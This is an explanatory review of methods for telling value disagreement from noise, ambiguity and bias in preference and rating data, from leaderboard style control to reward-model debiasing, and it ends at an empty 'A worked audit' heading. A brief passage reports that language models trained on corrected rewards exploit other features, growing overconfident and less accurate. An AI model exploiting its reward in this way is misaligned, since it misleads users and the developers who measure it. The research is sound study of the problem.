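*Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data* presents a model that tries to tell these situations apart for each item. One part learns the population's average preference and another learns how widely preferences are spread. The two parts are updated separately during training so that uncertainty about the average is not simply counted as disagreement. The results could be used to decide which items to send to more annotators and which to keep with their disagreement intact.

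On artificial data with known answers, the model was substantially better than a standard approach at ranking which items needed more ratings, and it estimated disagreement about as well. On divided items from HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset, its two estimates were less closely linked than those of the standard approach. That is desirable, but it does not show that either estimate is right. The most direct test of the rule was a preliminary simulation with held-out annotators, in which the rule sent items in the predicted direction.

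The rule could save money by directing new ratings to the items that need them. But "preserve" is a poor default when each rater has judged an item only once. A settled 60–40 split could mean that 60% of people always prefer one response, or that everyone chooses it 60% of the time. Adding raters would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right. A developer who plans to train separate models for different groups should first have the same raters judge the same items again, to avoid personalising a model to choices that people would reverse a week later.

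### Clarifying the task and discussing it

Asking the same raters again won't reveal ambiguity if each has settled on one reading of the prompt, as may happen with the PostgreSQL prompt from Zhang and colleagues. The developer can test for ambiguity by adding a sentence that specifies what the user wants and asking the raters again. If the disagreement disappears, it came from the prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest interviewing 10–20 annotators about how they interpret words such as "helpful".

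A clarification should settle what the question means without telling raters which answer to prefer. In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement about hate speech, but that does not show that the raters' personal opinions had been the same. If a developer adds "prefer shorter answers" to the instructions and everyone then picks the shorter one, their agreement shows only that they followed the instruction.

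The format of the task affects which items look ambiguous. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 annotators judged 720 pairs of AI responses both by rating each response separately and by comparing the two. Overall agreement was similar in both formats, but the items with large disagreements mostly differed, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. An annotator's preference in one format matched their preference in the other 60% of the time.

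Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the design of the task than on the items. This may overstate the effect of the format. Each item had only two annotators, and they did not repeat the task in the same format, so ordinary noise could explain much of the change between formats. Still, a developer should be wary of permanently labelling an item "ambiguous" after one round in one format.

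Discussion can resolve some of the disagreement that remains. In 2018, Schaekermann and colleagues had crowd workers discuss cases on which they disagreed, in an objective task and a subjective one. Whether they reached agreement depended on how much they had disagreed at first and why, and on the amount and quality of the discussion. Chen and Zhang's *Judgment Sieve* (2023) used an initial round of ratings to estimate ambiguity and disagreement separately, then gave raters more context for ambiguous items and had them discuss contested ones. This reduced uncertainty about the most uncertain items in tasks on word similarity and toxic comments.

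The main objection to discussion is that people may give in to the group. Three raters who like brevity could join the other seven because they are tired of arguing, and the record would then show a consensus that didn't exist before the discussion. VariErr reduces this pressure by keeping reasons anonymous, but doesn't remove it. On the newspaper item, another annotator had answered that 5 or 6 cents contradicts $5. That annotator later rejected their own reason, although two of the other three accepted it. The annotator may have noticed a flaw in the reasoning or been swayed by the different answers on the page, and we can't tell which from the verdict alone.

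Some convergence would happen without any persuasion. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that two annotators barely agreed on how subjective certain texts were, but agreed fairly well when they rated the same texts again. Their new scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, which was higher than either annotator's correlation with their own earlier scores. But the sample deliberately included texts on which the first scores were far apart. If some of those scores were unusually high or low by chance, new scores would tend to be closer together even if neither annotator had changed their mind.

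A control group can separate these effects. The developer randomly assigns raters either to judge the divided pairs again or to read reasons from both sides first. If 20% change their vote without seeing any reasons and 35% change it after reading them, the reasons account for about 15 percentage points. To test for conformity, the developer can show another group the same reasons along with the vote count. If that group moves more towards the majority, the vote count explains the difference. Raters should enter their new votes privately, and repeating the test a week later would show whether the change lasts.

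### Stable ratings can still be biased

All of these tests can fail when people hold a mistaken view firmly and defend it sincerely. On the panel where three pharmacists disagree with seven raters who share a misconception, the seven will probably give the same answers next month, write coherent reasons and accept each other's. Persistent disagreement will be high, and the labeller–judge pairs will form two clear groups. A developer who relied on these results alone would record the misconception as a viewpoint.

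Someone with real but conflicting values may also give unstable answers, which can be mistaken for noise. Saravanan and colleagues therefore do not claim that persistent disagreement always reflects a difference in values. The tests can rule out explanations, but once noise and ambiguity are unlikely, the developer still has to check for bias by editing features and comparing the votes with trusted labels. Whether a stable view then deserves weight depends on the target and on who has standing to decide.

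### A sequence for deciding

It makes sense to start with the cheapest tests and use the slower ones only on disagreement that survives them.

1. Draw a random sample of pairs and have the same raters judge them again after a few days, with the order reversed and a "no preference" option. If many choose that option, record a tie and stop forcing a choice.
2. Compare how often raters contradict themselves with how often they contradict each other. If the two rates are close, most of the disagreement is noise, and averaging more votes is reasonable. Do not remove people merely for disagreeing with the majority.
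3. If raters differ more from each other than from themselves, ask several on each side what they took the prompt and instructions to mean. If their readings differ, clarify the wording and collect new votes.
4. If they still disagree, ask for written reasons and have raters review them later, without names or vote counts. Correct a vote if its author withdraws it because of a specific mistake, such as a misread number.
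5. Check any factual claims in the surviving reasons against a trusted source, and test whether an irrelevant feature is moving the votes. Experts may be needed here, as with the pharmacists.
6. Treat what remains as probable value disagreement. If only a few people have rated the pair, recruit more from the population that the target refers to, so that the data show how common each view is. Before comparing average scores between groups, check whether the groups use the rating scale in the same way.

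A developer who cannot carry out all six steps should at least keep each rater's individual votes, with an anonymous identifier and any reasons they gave. Analysts can then return to the same raters later, which they can't do if the project stored only the majority's choice.

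## Comparing groups of raters who may use the scale differently

Suppose people in two countries score the same AI responses for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The average score is 3.8 in country A and 3.1 in country B. B's raters may like the responses less because they value different things. They may take "helpful" to mean actionable, while A's raters take it to mean informative. Or they may like the responses just as much but reserve the top scores for exceptional ones.

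The scores need adjusting only if B's raters use the scale more strictly. Asking them to rate the responses again would not show which explanation is right, since they would probably give the same scores.

A rating question has measurement invariance if people who hold the same view answer it the same way, whichever group they belong to. Researchers call a failure of invariance on a particular question differential item functioning. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that averaging across groups is then misleading, because the groups have interpreted the same question differently.

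When raters choose between two responses, a rater who takes a point off everything still makes the same choice, because both responses lose the point. A different reading of "helpful" can still affect the choice by favouring one response over the other.

### Why ratings do not set a common scale

Suppose raters only say whether each response is helpful. In a simple model, the probability that a member of group *g* calls response *i* helpful is

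1 / (1 + e^−(m_g − t_gi)).

Here *m*_g is the group's mean view of the model's responses, and the threshold *t*_gi is how favourable that view has to be before a typical member calls response *i* helpful. A stricter group has higher thresholds on every response, while a group that reads "helpful" differently has higher thresholds on some responses than on others. A difference in values can appear in *m*_g if it affects all the responses, or in *t*_gi if it affects only one kind.

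If we add 1 to a group's mean view and 1 to all its thresholds, every difference *m* − *t* stays the same, and so does every predicted rating. We therefore can't distinguish the original values from the shifted ones by collecting more ratings of the same kind. The analyst has to assume that something is comparable across the groups, and the items for which they assume this are called anchors.

In the following invented example, the five anchors are answers to plain factual questions. The contested item is a reply that offers sympathy but no next steps to someone with a new diagnosis. The last column compares log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which equal *m* − *t* in this model.

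| Response | A's raters who call it helpful | B's raters who call it helpful | B's log-odds minus A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | 88% | 73% | −1 |
| Anchor 2 | 73% | 50% | −1 |
| Anchor 3 | 50% | 27% | −1 |
| Anchor 4 | 27% | 12% | −1 |
| Anchor 5 | 12% | 5% | −1 |
| Contested reply | 50% | 8% | −2.5 |

With A's mean view set at 0, each of these explanations reproduces B's percentages exactly:

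| Assumption | B's mean view | B's anchor thresholds, compared with A's | B's threshold for the contested reply, compared with A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups apply the same standard to the anchors | −1 | Same | 1.5 higher |
| Both groups think equally well of the responses | 0 | 1 higher | 2.5 higher |
| Both groups apply the same standard to the contested reply | −2.5 | 1.5 lower | Same |

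In every row, B's threshold for the contested reply is 1.5 higher than A's, relative to the anchors. The ratings establish this difference, but not whether B has a lower opinion of the responses in general or a stricter standard.

They also do not explain the extra 1.5. If B's raters say "helpful" means giving someone steps to follow, the developer could ask separately how supportive and how actionable the reply is. If both groups understand the word the same way, and B's raters think a sick person deserves practical advice, the gap reflects a difference in values.

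### Choosing anchors

The methods in the first two rows of the table treat the same anchor gap in opposite ways. Tests of measurement invariance usually assume that thresholds on the anchors are equal across groups, so the common gap of 1 counts as a real difference between the groups. Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of hypothetical cases that everyone rates. Because all the raters have the same information about each case, the analyst assumes they see it the same way, attributes the gap to scale use and removes it.

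That is reasonable if the vignette describes an answer with one minor factual error and asks how accurate it is. It is much less reasonable if the vignette describes a joke and asks how offensive it is, because two groups can read the same description and sincerely disagree, and the adjustment would then remove their disagreement.

Anchors should therefore measure the same quality as the contested item but lack the features that the groups may value differently. Suppose B's raters use the scale as A's do but dislike long answers, and all five anchors are long. An analyst who mistakes the gap of 1 for strictness will add 1 to B's log-odds on every item. This correction hides their real dislike of long answers, and it makes them look biased in favour of short answers that both groups like equally.

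A poor anchor can also hide a bias. Suppose B's raters mark down anything written in an unfamiliar dialect, and both the anchors and the contested response use that dialect. The gap between the groups will be the same on all six items, so a test for differential item functioning will not detect the bias. An analyst who assumes equal thresholds will record it as B's lower opinion of the responses.

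Using several anchors gives some protection against a faulty one. If one of the five had a gap of −3.5 instead of −1, the average gap would be −1.5. The contested reply's extra gap would shrink from 1.5 to 1, and the four sound anchors would seem to favour B by 0.5. The median gap would still be −1. But if three of the five anchors were faulty in the same way, the median gap would come from a faulty anchor. Selecting anchors because they show similar gaps assumes that most items are sound, so it also helps to have people from both groups read the anchors and explain their ratings.

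*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared a hate speech scale built from people's ratings with one built from the ratings of nine AI models. Both used the same ten questions about each comment, on topics ranging from sentiment to genocide. To line up the scales, the researchers shifted one so that the sentiment question had the same position on both. If AI models interpret that question differently from people, every other question will appear out of place by the same amount. The distances between questions stay the same whichever question is used as the anchor, so the finding that dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the AI scale than on the human one does not depend on the choice of sentiment.

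### How V-Dem compares experts across countries

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) has dealt with this problem among the over 5,000 experts it has recruited to rate political institutions around the world. It aims for at least five experts on each question about a country. One question asks how free people are from political killings by the state, on a scale from 0 (killings are systematic) to 4 (there are none). The middle options include "somewhat respected" and "mostly respected", which experts can interpret differently.

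*The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) describes how the V–Dem project adjusts for experts who use the scale differently. The model assumes that each expert perceives a country's true level with some error, then uses personal cut-offs to turn that perception into a category. For example, if two experts both perceive a level of 0.8, one whose cut-off between categories 2 and 3 is 0.5 reports a 3, while one whose cut-off is 1.0 reports a 2.

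Experts on the same country usually rate the same decades, so the model can compare their cut-offs. But most experts rate only one country, which makes countries hard to compare. Lenient experts on a repressive country can give the same scores as strict experts on a freer one.

V-Dem links countries in two ways. About 600 "bridge coders" have rated more than one country over a long period, averaging 2.5 countries each. Since 2015–16, experts have also rated vignettes about imaginary countries, which require no knowledge of a real case. The project's researchers aimed to place each vignette near the boundary between two categories, where experts with different cut-offs are most likely to give different answers. They replace vignettes that experts rank inconsistently.

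The project's historians rate the period before 1900 and roughly the next 20 years. Other experts also rate those later years, and many historians gave them higher scores than the other experts did. Pemstein and colleagues attribute this to a lower standard, since conditions in most countries were worse before 1900, and they adjust for it. That is plausible, but some historians may also know facts about those years that the other experts don't, so the overlap doesn't establish why the groups differ.

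Where links are scarce, the result depends heavily on the model's starting assumption. An earlier version started by assuming that every country was near the middle of the scale. That version lowered the Netherlands' estimate for 2013–14, the only period in which all the experts agreed that there were no political killings. The current version starts from the experts' average ratings, in effect assuming that they all use the scale the same way. It then adjusts if there is evidence from bridge coders or vignettes that they don't. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that differences in scale use remain in the estimates where links are sparse.

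Comparing the order of ratings as well as their level can help distinguish real disagreement from different uses of the scale. *IRT models for expert-coded panel data* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2017) plots individual experts' ratings of political killings. Most experts on a country reported the same rises and falls at different levels, which different cut-offs between scale points could explain. But one expert on Russia rated the Stalin years, the worst period, as the freest from political killings. Different cut-offs can't explain that rating because they can't reverse the order of the periods.

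Marquardt and Pemstein also simulated experts to test whether such adjustments are worthwhile. Models that allowed for differences in scale use and reliability beat plain averages when the experts differed in those ways, and performed about as well when the experts didn't. Marquardt and Pemstein acknowledge that mistakes the experts share are hard to correct afterwards.

### Dialect, identity and toxicity ratings

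Toxicity ratings are harder to anchor because the groups may disagree about what is toxic. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which learning an author's likely race or dialect changed annotators' judgments. An annotator might withdraw a "toxic" label because they had misunderstood a phrase that is ordinary in the author's dialect, or they might withdraw it to avoid seeming prejudiced, in which case their view may not have changed. Explaining what the phrase means, without mentioning the author's race, would help to distinguish these reasons.

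*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) compared people's toxicity ratings with their identities and beliefs. Participants who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. General strictness cannot explain this pattern, because it would have moved both ratings in the same direction.

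As in the dialect case discussed earlier, the higher ratings of harmless messages are a bias if raters were supposed to apply a written policy, but a finding if the aim was to survey their attitudes. The study reports associations, so it does not show how the beliefs affected the ratings. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) points out that questionnaires reveal little about whether workers try to set their beliefs aside when they label.

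*Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) analyses about 10,000 people's ratings of 50,000 social media comments. At the same estimated level of hatefulness, people were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments that targeted their own racial group. They may recognise insults that others miss, or they may judge the same insult more severely.

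The comparison does not show which group is mistaken, because the estimates of hatefulness come from the raters themselves. Suppose members of a targeted group flag 60% of certain comments and everyone else flags 40%. If members make up a tenth of the panel, the average is 42%, and the members' rate looks 18 points too high. If they make up nine-tenths, the average is 58%, and everyone else's rate looks 18 points too low. The gap is 20 points either way, and whose standard a platform should use depends on who has the standing to judge these comments.

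Sachdeva and colleagues call the pattern "sensitivity" rather than "bias" because "bias" would imply a true label, which they do not think exists. They do not consider all sensitivity warranted, and they reject the kind that reinforces white supremacy. Other papers use different names for the rater adjustment in the same corpus. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) calls each rater's position on the scale their "perspective (severity)". *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) describes the scale as adjusting for "annotator severity bias", though the calculation does not show which name is more accurate.

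Finding differential item functioning does not explain why it occurs. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that people of different ages and personalities answered questions about hate speech in systematically different ways, but it cautions that these differences do not directly show how people's beliefs differ.

Some study designs can narrow down why groups of raters differ. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compares specialised pools of raters with a control pool, and measures identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats separately. If two pools differed on identity attacks but agreed on profanity, a general difference in strictness would be an unlikely cause.

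In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), one group of annotators describes their identity before labelling ambiguous posts and another does so afterwards. Both groups write at least 50 words explaining each label. Those explanations could show whether someone recognised a coded reference that others missed, in which case the annotators differ in knowledge and not only in values. The posts are deliberately hard, so any effect of describing identity first would probably be smaller in ordinary data.

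### AI raters on a scale built by people

Groups of raters can also include AI judges. Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine models on the scale built from people's ratings, and all nine flagged hateful content more readily than the median person. If that were the only difference, subtracting one number per model would correct it.

The models also seemed to interpret some questions differently from people. Relative to their general tendency to flag comments, they were more likely to apply the overall label "hate speech" but usually less likely to label a comment dehumanising, violent or genocidal. Examples of the largest disagreements suggest that they interpreted the severe questions more literally than people did and the overall label more broadly. A single correction for leniency across all questions would therefore make some of their answers worse.

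Reversing the order of the ten questions made four of the models significantly less likely to flag content. This effect is a bias if the ratings are meant to measure the content of the comment.

Differences between target groups are harder to interpret. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. The expected level comes from human raters, so the models may be too sensitive to comments about Muslims, or the raters may have missed some of the hostility in them. Finding out would require checking the comments against a written policy.

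The models could agree closely without using the scale properly. On the question about violence, their agreement beyond chance was 0.76, but the estimated cut-offs between the five answer options were out of order, so a higher answer did not reliably mark a higher step on the scale.

### When correlation hides different scale use

A correlation can hide differences in scale use because it doesn't depend on how high each rater's scores are overall. If one person scores three responses 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, although they never give the same response the same score.

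In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) found this problem when they re-analysed their own study of emotional text. Eight AI systems had summarised 290 Bangla sentences in emojis, and three fluent speakers had rated from 1 to 5 how well each summary captured the emotion. The correlations between raters were 0.17, 0.18 and 0.17, which the researchers had first described as low but positive agreement. But the raters' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that, unlike correlation, counts differences in average score, was only 0.014, almost exactly the level expected by chance.

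Subtracting each rater's average score would remove the difference in level, but it would not make the raters agree. Correlations between raters are already unaffected by that difference, and they were still weak. Every rater scored every system on every sentence, so a rater's generosity raised all eight systems equally and could not change their ranking. The three raters' rankings were still almost unrelated, with correlations of −0.36, 0.07 and 0.00. Removing one rater changed the winning system in two of the three possible cases.

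The three people disagreed partly about length. One person's score rose by about 0.33 points with each additional emoji and another's by about 0.09, while the third's showed no clear change. The first person may have been swayed by quantity, or may have thought that more emojis conveyed the emotion better. Adding redundant emojis to some summaries would help to distinguish these explanations.

Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would need 27 raters with the current number of sentences, and that with only three raters, no number of sentences would be enough. A panel of three also cannot show whether a preference for more emojis is common among Bangla speakers or peculiar to one rater.

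## Correcting preference data without removing real preferences

If tests show that a cue such as length sways the votes, and the developer has decided that part of its influence is an error, the correction should remove only that part. Most corrections in use remove all of the cue's influence, because a program can easily count the words in a reply but can't measure how many of them the reader wanted.

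### Adding a style term and then dropping it

The formula that turns the gap between two scores into a chance of winning is known as the Bradley–Terry model. Leaderboards use it to score AI models from people's votes. To adjust for length, an analyst adds a term for it, so that the probability of A's reply beating B's becomes

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + g × d)).

Here *d* is how much longer A's reply is, in standard units, and *g* is the length coefficient. The analyst estimates the scores and *g* together from all the votes, then ranks the models by their scores alone. The ranking therefore predicts which model would win if both replies were equally long.

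Suppose two models each win half their matches against each other, but the first always writes replies one unit longer. If *g* is 0.25, the formula gives an even chance only when the first model's score is 0.25 lower than the second's. The first model therefore ranks below the second when they are ranked by score alone, without the length term.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to correct preference judgments for length. AlpacaEval has an AI judge compare each model's replies with those of a baseline model. The paper fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts and used it to predict what they would have been if the replies had been equally long. This correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and one based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the AI judge had given length more weight than people did. The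 result does not show that people's own preference for length was a mistake, because the human votes still included that preference.

Those human votes came from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (August 2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for differences in length, headings, bold text and lists. They divided each difference by the two replies' combined total, so replies of 520 and 500 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by 2%, while replies of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 33%. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

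Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025 (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *RSI Arena*). But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site made the unadjusted ranking the default for AI search in August 2025, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 it added terms for two biases in a new kind of vote: voters favoured the reply on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

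Some controls are harder to justify than a control for position. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also controls for loading time. This makes sense if the leaderboard is meant to measure the quality of the text, but not if it is meant to measure which service people would rather use. Controlling for tone can even remove something the user asked for. Arena found that very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a model to "roast" them.

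### What style terms can and cannot separate

Adjusting for style can affect which model ranks first. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same starting point, and people compared the results with NVIDIA's own version. NVIDIA's model scored 1,182 points and the best of the ten scored 1,161. With style control, the scores were 1,095 and 1,094, respectively. Whether NVIDIA's model was better depends on whether people had good reason to like its style, and the regression used for style control doesn't show that.

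The agents then trained their models further using people's votes, and a second round of voting followed. Huang and colleagues estimated the style coefficients separately each time:

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

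Each round had only about 800 to 1,100 usable votes, so chance could explain much of the variation. The features also tend to occur together, which makes it hard to say which of them swayed people.

One model's replies grew from a median of 61 tokens to 508 between the rounds, and its style-adjusted gap to NVIDIA's model shrank from 207 points to 35. The adjustment did not cancel the benefit of writing more. The short replies may have left out things people needed, or the adjustment may have removed only part of the appeal of length.

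The features remain hard to separate even with far more votes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French votes on 116 models in *What Wins a Vote?*, using data collected on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. When bold text was the only style feature in the regression, a reply with one standard deviation more of it had 27.0% higher odds of winning. Adding other formatting reduced the figure to 19.0%, and then adding length and measures of language reduced it to 11.0%.

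Length seemed to matter most when replies were short. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter replies, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. We would expect this if length partly measures completeness, since a short reply is more likely to have left something out. A single length coefficient averages these two effects.

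The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the live site, which uses its own adjustment, GPT-5.3 went from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. How plausible this looks depends on whether one already expects GPT-5.3 to lead, so Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with capability tests that do not use votes. For the 38 models also in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of this kind, the correlation with the index was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment.

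The raw ranking also matched six other capability tests slightly better than the formatting-adjusted ranking did, though these differences could all be due to chance. These results therefore provide no evidence that the adjustment made the ranking a better measure of capability. Better models may format their answers better, in which case style control removes part of what makes them good. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and conclude that only an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed could separate the explanations.

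### How a correction can delete a preference

Suppose the length coefficient is 0.5 for every 100 words, of which 0.3 reflects useful detail that raters value and 0.2 is bias. Response A is 100 words longer than response B but scores 0.2 lower on everything else combined.

| Treatment of length | Length's contribution | Other qualities | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +0.5 | −0.2 | A leads by 0.3 |
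| Remove only the bias | +0.3 | −0.2 | A leads by 0.1 |
| Drop the whole length term | 0 | −0.2 | B leads by 0.2 |

Dropping the whole length term does more harm here than leaving it in. The uncorrected score is off by 0.2 but still ranks the right response higher, while the fully corrected score is off by 0.3 and ranks the wrong one higher. More generally, when one response is 100 words longer but worse in other respects, dropping the term gives the wrong ranking if that response is worse by less than 0.3, and keeping the term gives the wrong ranking if it is worse by between 0.3 and 0.5.

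More votes of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the 0.5 but would not separate it into 0.3 and 0.2. To do that, the developer can write two longer versions of each response in a set of short ones, one adding 100 words of repetition and the other adding 100 words of relevant detail. Raters then compare each longer version with the short one, in random order. If the figures in the example are right, the padded version will win about 55% of the time (0.2 in log-odds) and the detailed version about 62% (0.5). With 1,500 independent votes, the margin of error on the padding effect would be about ±0.1. Narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 6,000 votes.

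The experiment depends most on the normative assumption that nobody values repetition for its own sake. The developer can gather evidence on this by telling raters that the two versions make the same points and asking whether they would still choose the longer one. The experiment also assumes that length influences raters as much in edited responses as in ordinary ones, and that repetition does not annoy them. If repetition annoys raters enough to cancel the appeal of length, the developer will find no bias even though there is one.

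Even a correct split is an average, so subtracting 0.2 gives the same corrected score whether all raters value the detail or only some do.

### Correcting a reward model

Bias in a reward model changes how the language model trained on it writes, rather than just changing a ranking as leaderboard bias does. Many reward models depend heavily on style. *SteerRM* (2026) cites a benchmark where many reward models did little better than chance on hard items that control for style.

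One remedy is to train the reward model on extra pairs that differ only in the cue. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this with pairs written to counter the five cues they had studied. The extra training reduced the reward models' disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5% of test pairs. The average gap between how often the models and people favoured the version with the cue fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, while overall performance on RewardBench was maintained. The comparison with people is a strength of the study, because a model with no preference for lists would fail to reflect that people like them.

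If the developer marks each extra pair as a tie, the reward model learns to ignore the cue. The model may instead learn to penalize the cue, even when people want it, if the developer always marks the plainer version as better.

Another approach is to give the reward model separate outputs for quality and length, and discard the length output before training the language model. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes one such method, ODIN. ODIN could over-correct in the same way as a leaderboard. If useful detail and word count rise together in the training data, part of the value of the detail may end up in the length output. CARE, which infers its factors from judges' scores, runs a similar risk when it keeps only the factor labeled quality.

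Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and subtract the cue's estimated contribution from its scores:

corrected reward = original reward − g × feature.

Other methods intervene inside the reward model while it is scoring. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) does this for five features, which it measures with simple counts such as the number of characters or exclamation marks. These counts don't measure how much of a feature's influence on the score is a mistake.

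#### Signs of over-correction

The strength of the correction matters as well as the method. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a weight controls how strongly training discourages reliance on the biased feature. At a weight of 1, the reward model's dependence on the feature fell substantially, and its accuracy on RewardBench was the highest of the settings tested. At much higher weights, the measured bias was low but accuracy dropped significantly, so choosing the weight by the bias measure alone would have led to too strong a correction.

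*One Bias After Another* (2026) aims to ensure that wordiness alone never makes the reward model prefer a wrong answer, rather than to remove all preference between long and short answers. It uses school mathematics questions, whose answers can be correct whether brief or wordy. This is a good target for questions with checkable answers, but it is less helpful for advice or explanations, where extra words can change how useful a correct answer is.

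In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show that removing one bias can strengthen another. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a reward that lost 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened replies, as intended, but it also made them sound more confident and lowered accuracy on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

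The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so it shows that the problem can happen but not how often it does. Some of the extra confidence may have come from brevity, since a short answer has less room for caveats.

The usual tests would miss this problem. If a developer estimates a feature's contribution on a set of existing responses and subtracts it, rerunning the same regression on them will show no remaining contribution, whether or not the correction was good. But the language model then learns to write new responses that score well under the corrected reward, and these may exploit a different feature. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another bias and an over-correction can all produce identical results on existing responses, even if the tester knows each response's true quality. They reviewed 30 published methods and found none with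 enough reported evidence to tell these outcomes apart. They also report that length corrections more than doubled failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

### Alternatives to a correction

A developer who cannot estimate how much of an influence is bias can remove part of the influence rather than all or none of it.

**Developers can collect different evidence.** To measure accuracy, they can replace votes with checks of individual claims. For usefulness, they can ask raters to score correctness and level of detail separately, as Coyne suggests. Xu and colleagues also recommend combining comparisons with ratings and other kinds of feedback, since a choice between two responses leaves out much of what a rater thinks of each.

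Developers can keep the distribution of labels when they train a reward model. If 60% of raters choose a response, the developer can train the model to predict 60% instead of treating the response as the winner. According to Kraus and Kroll, whether this is worthwhile depends on the task. If raters are labelling something directly observable, such as how often a name appears in a document, there is one right answer and disagreement is noise. The spread of answers is part of the result when raters draw on their own beliefs and experiences, as they do when identifying sexist language. Some tasks fall in between, such as labelling an ambiguous image.

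When groups of raters consistently want different things, the developer can train a separate reward model for each group and let users choose between the models or combine their scores by an explicit rule. This requires repeated votes from the same raters and evidence that each group's members don't merely share a shortcut for judging responses.

The developer can leave the item unresolved by excluding the pair from training and keeping it, with all its votes, in a separate file. The file should also record why each item is there, so that someone can return to it when better evidence is available.

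### Distributional preference learning

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) propose a way to represent differences among raters without knowing who the raters are. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's vote but does not appear in the data, including the rater's values, the instructions they received and lapses of reasoning.

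An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, which averages over the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this averaging follows a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks a response by how often it would beat the alternatives. Comparisons do not record how strongly people feel, so a mild preference held by 60% of raters can outweigh an intense one held by 40%.

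Distributional preference learning gives each response a range of scores instead. In one version, the model learns a mean *m* and a variance *v* for each response, and the probability that a rater chooses A over B is

Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(v_A + v_B)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations above its mean. Suppose A's mean is one point higher than B's and B's scores hardly vary. If A's standard deviation is 0.5, raters should choose A 98% of the time. If it is 2, they should choose A only 69% of the time. The model can therefore infer a wide spread when votes on a response are less decisive than its average standing would predict. Another version learns the probability of each of several score levels, which can represent two opposed camps.

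The spread of raters' scores can change which response a developer picks. Suppose 60% of raters give a reply in favour of assisted dying a score of 1, the rest give it −1, and everyone gives a neutral reply 0.1. The first reply has the higher average, 0.2, but a cautious rule that compares the scores of the least satisfied tenth of raters would pick the neutral one. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a rule of this kind on data that mixed votes for helpfulness with votes for harmlessness. The rule made the reward model less likely to favour harmful replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

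The method preserves biases along with values because both are hidden context. If 30% of raters give a response an extra point because its jargon fools them, the distribution of scores is the same as if they had added the point because they enjoyed the jargon. If all raters are fooled and add the point, the mean rises and the spread stays the same, so even the cautious rule doesn't protect against the bias. Careless voting also brings the votes closer to an even split, which the model may represent as a wide spread of opinion.

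Later work deals with some of these problems. The model described earlier that learns the average preference and its spread separately helps distinguish a divided population from a shortage of ratings. Xu and colleagues point to MaxMin-RLHF (2024), which trains a language model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. This method protects a minority from being outvoted, but if the raters in the worst-served group share a shortcut, it gives their error the most influence.

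### A worked audit

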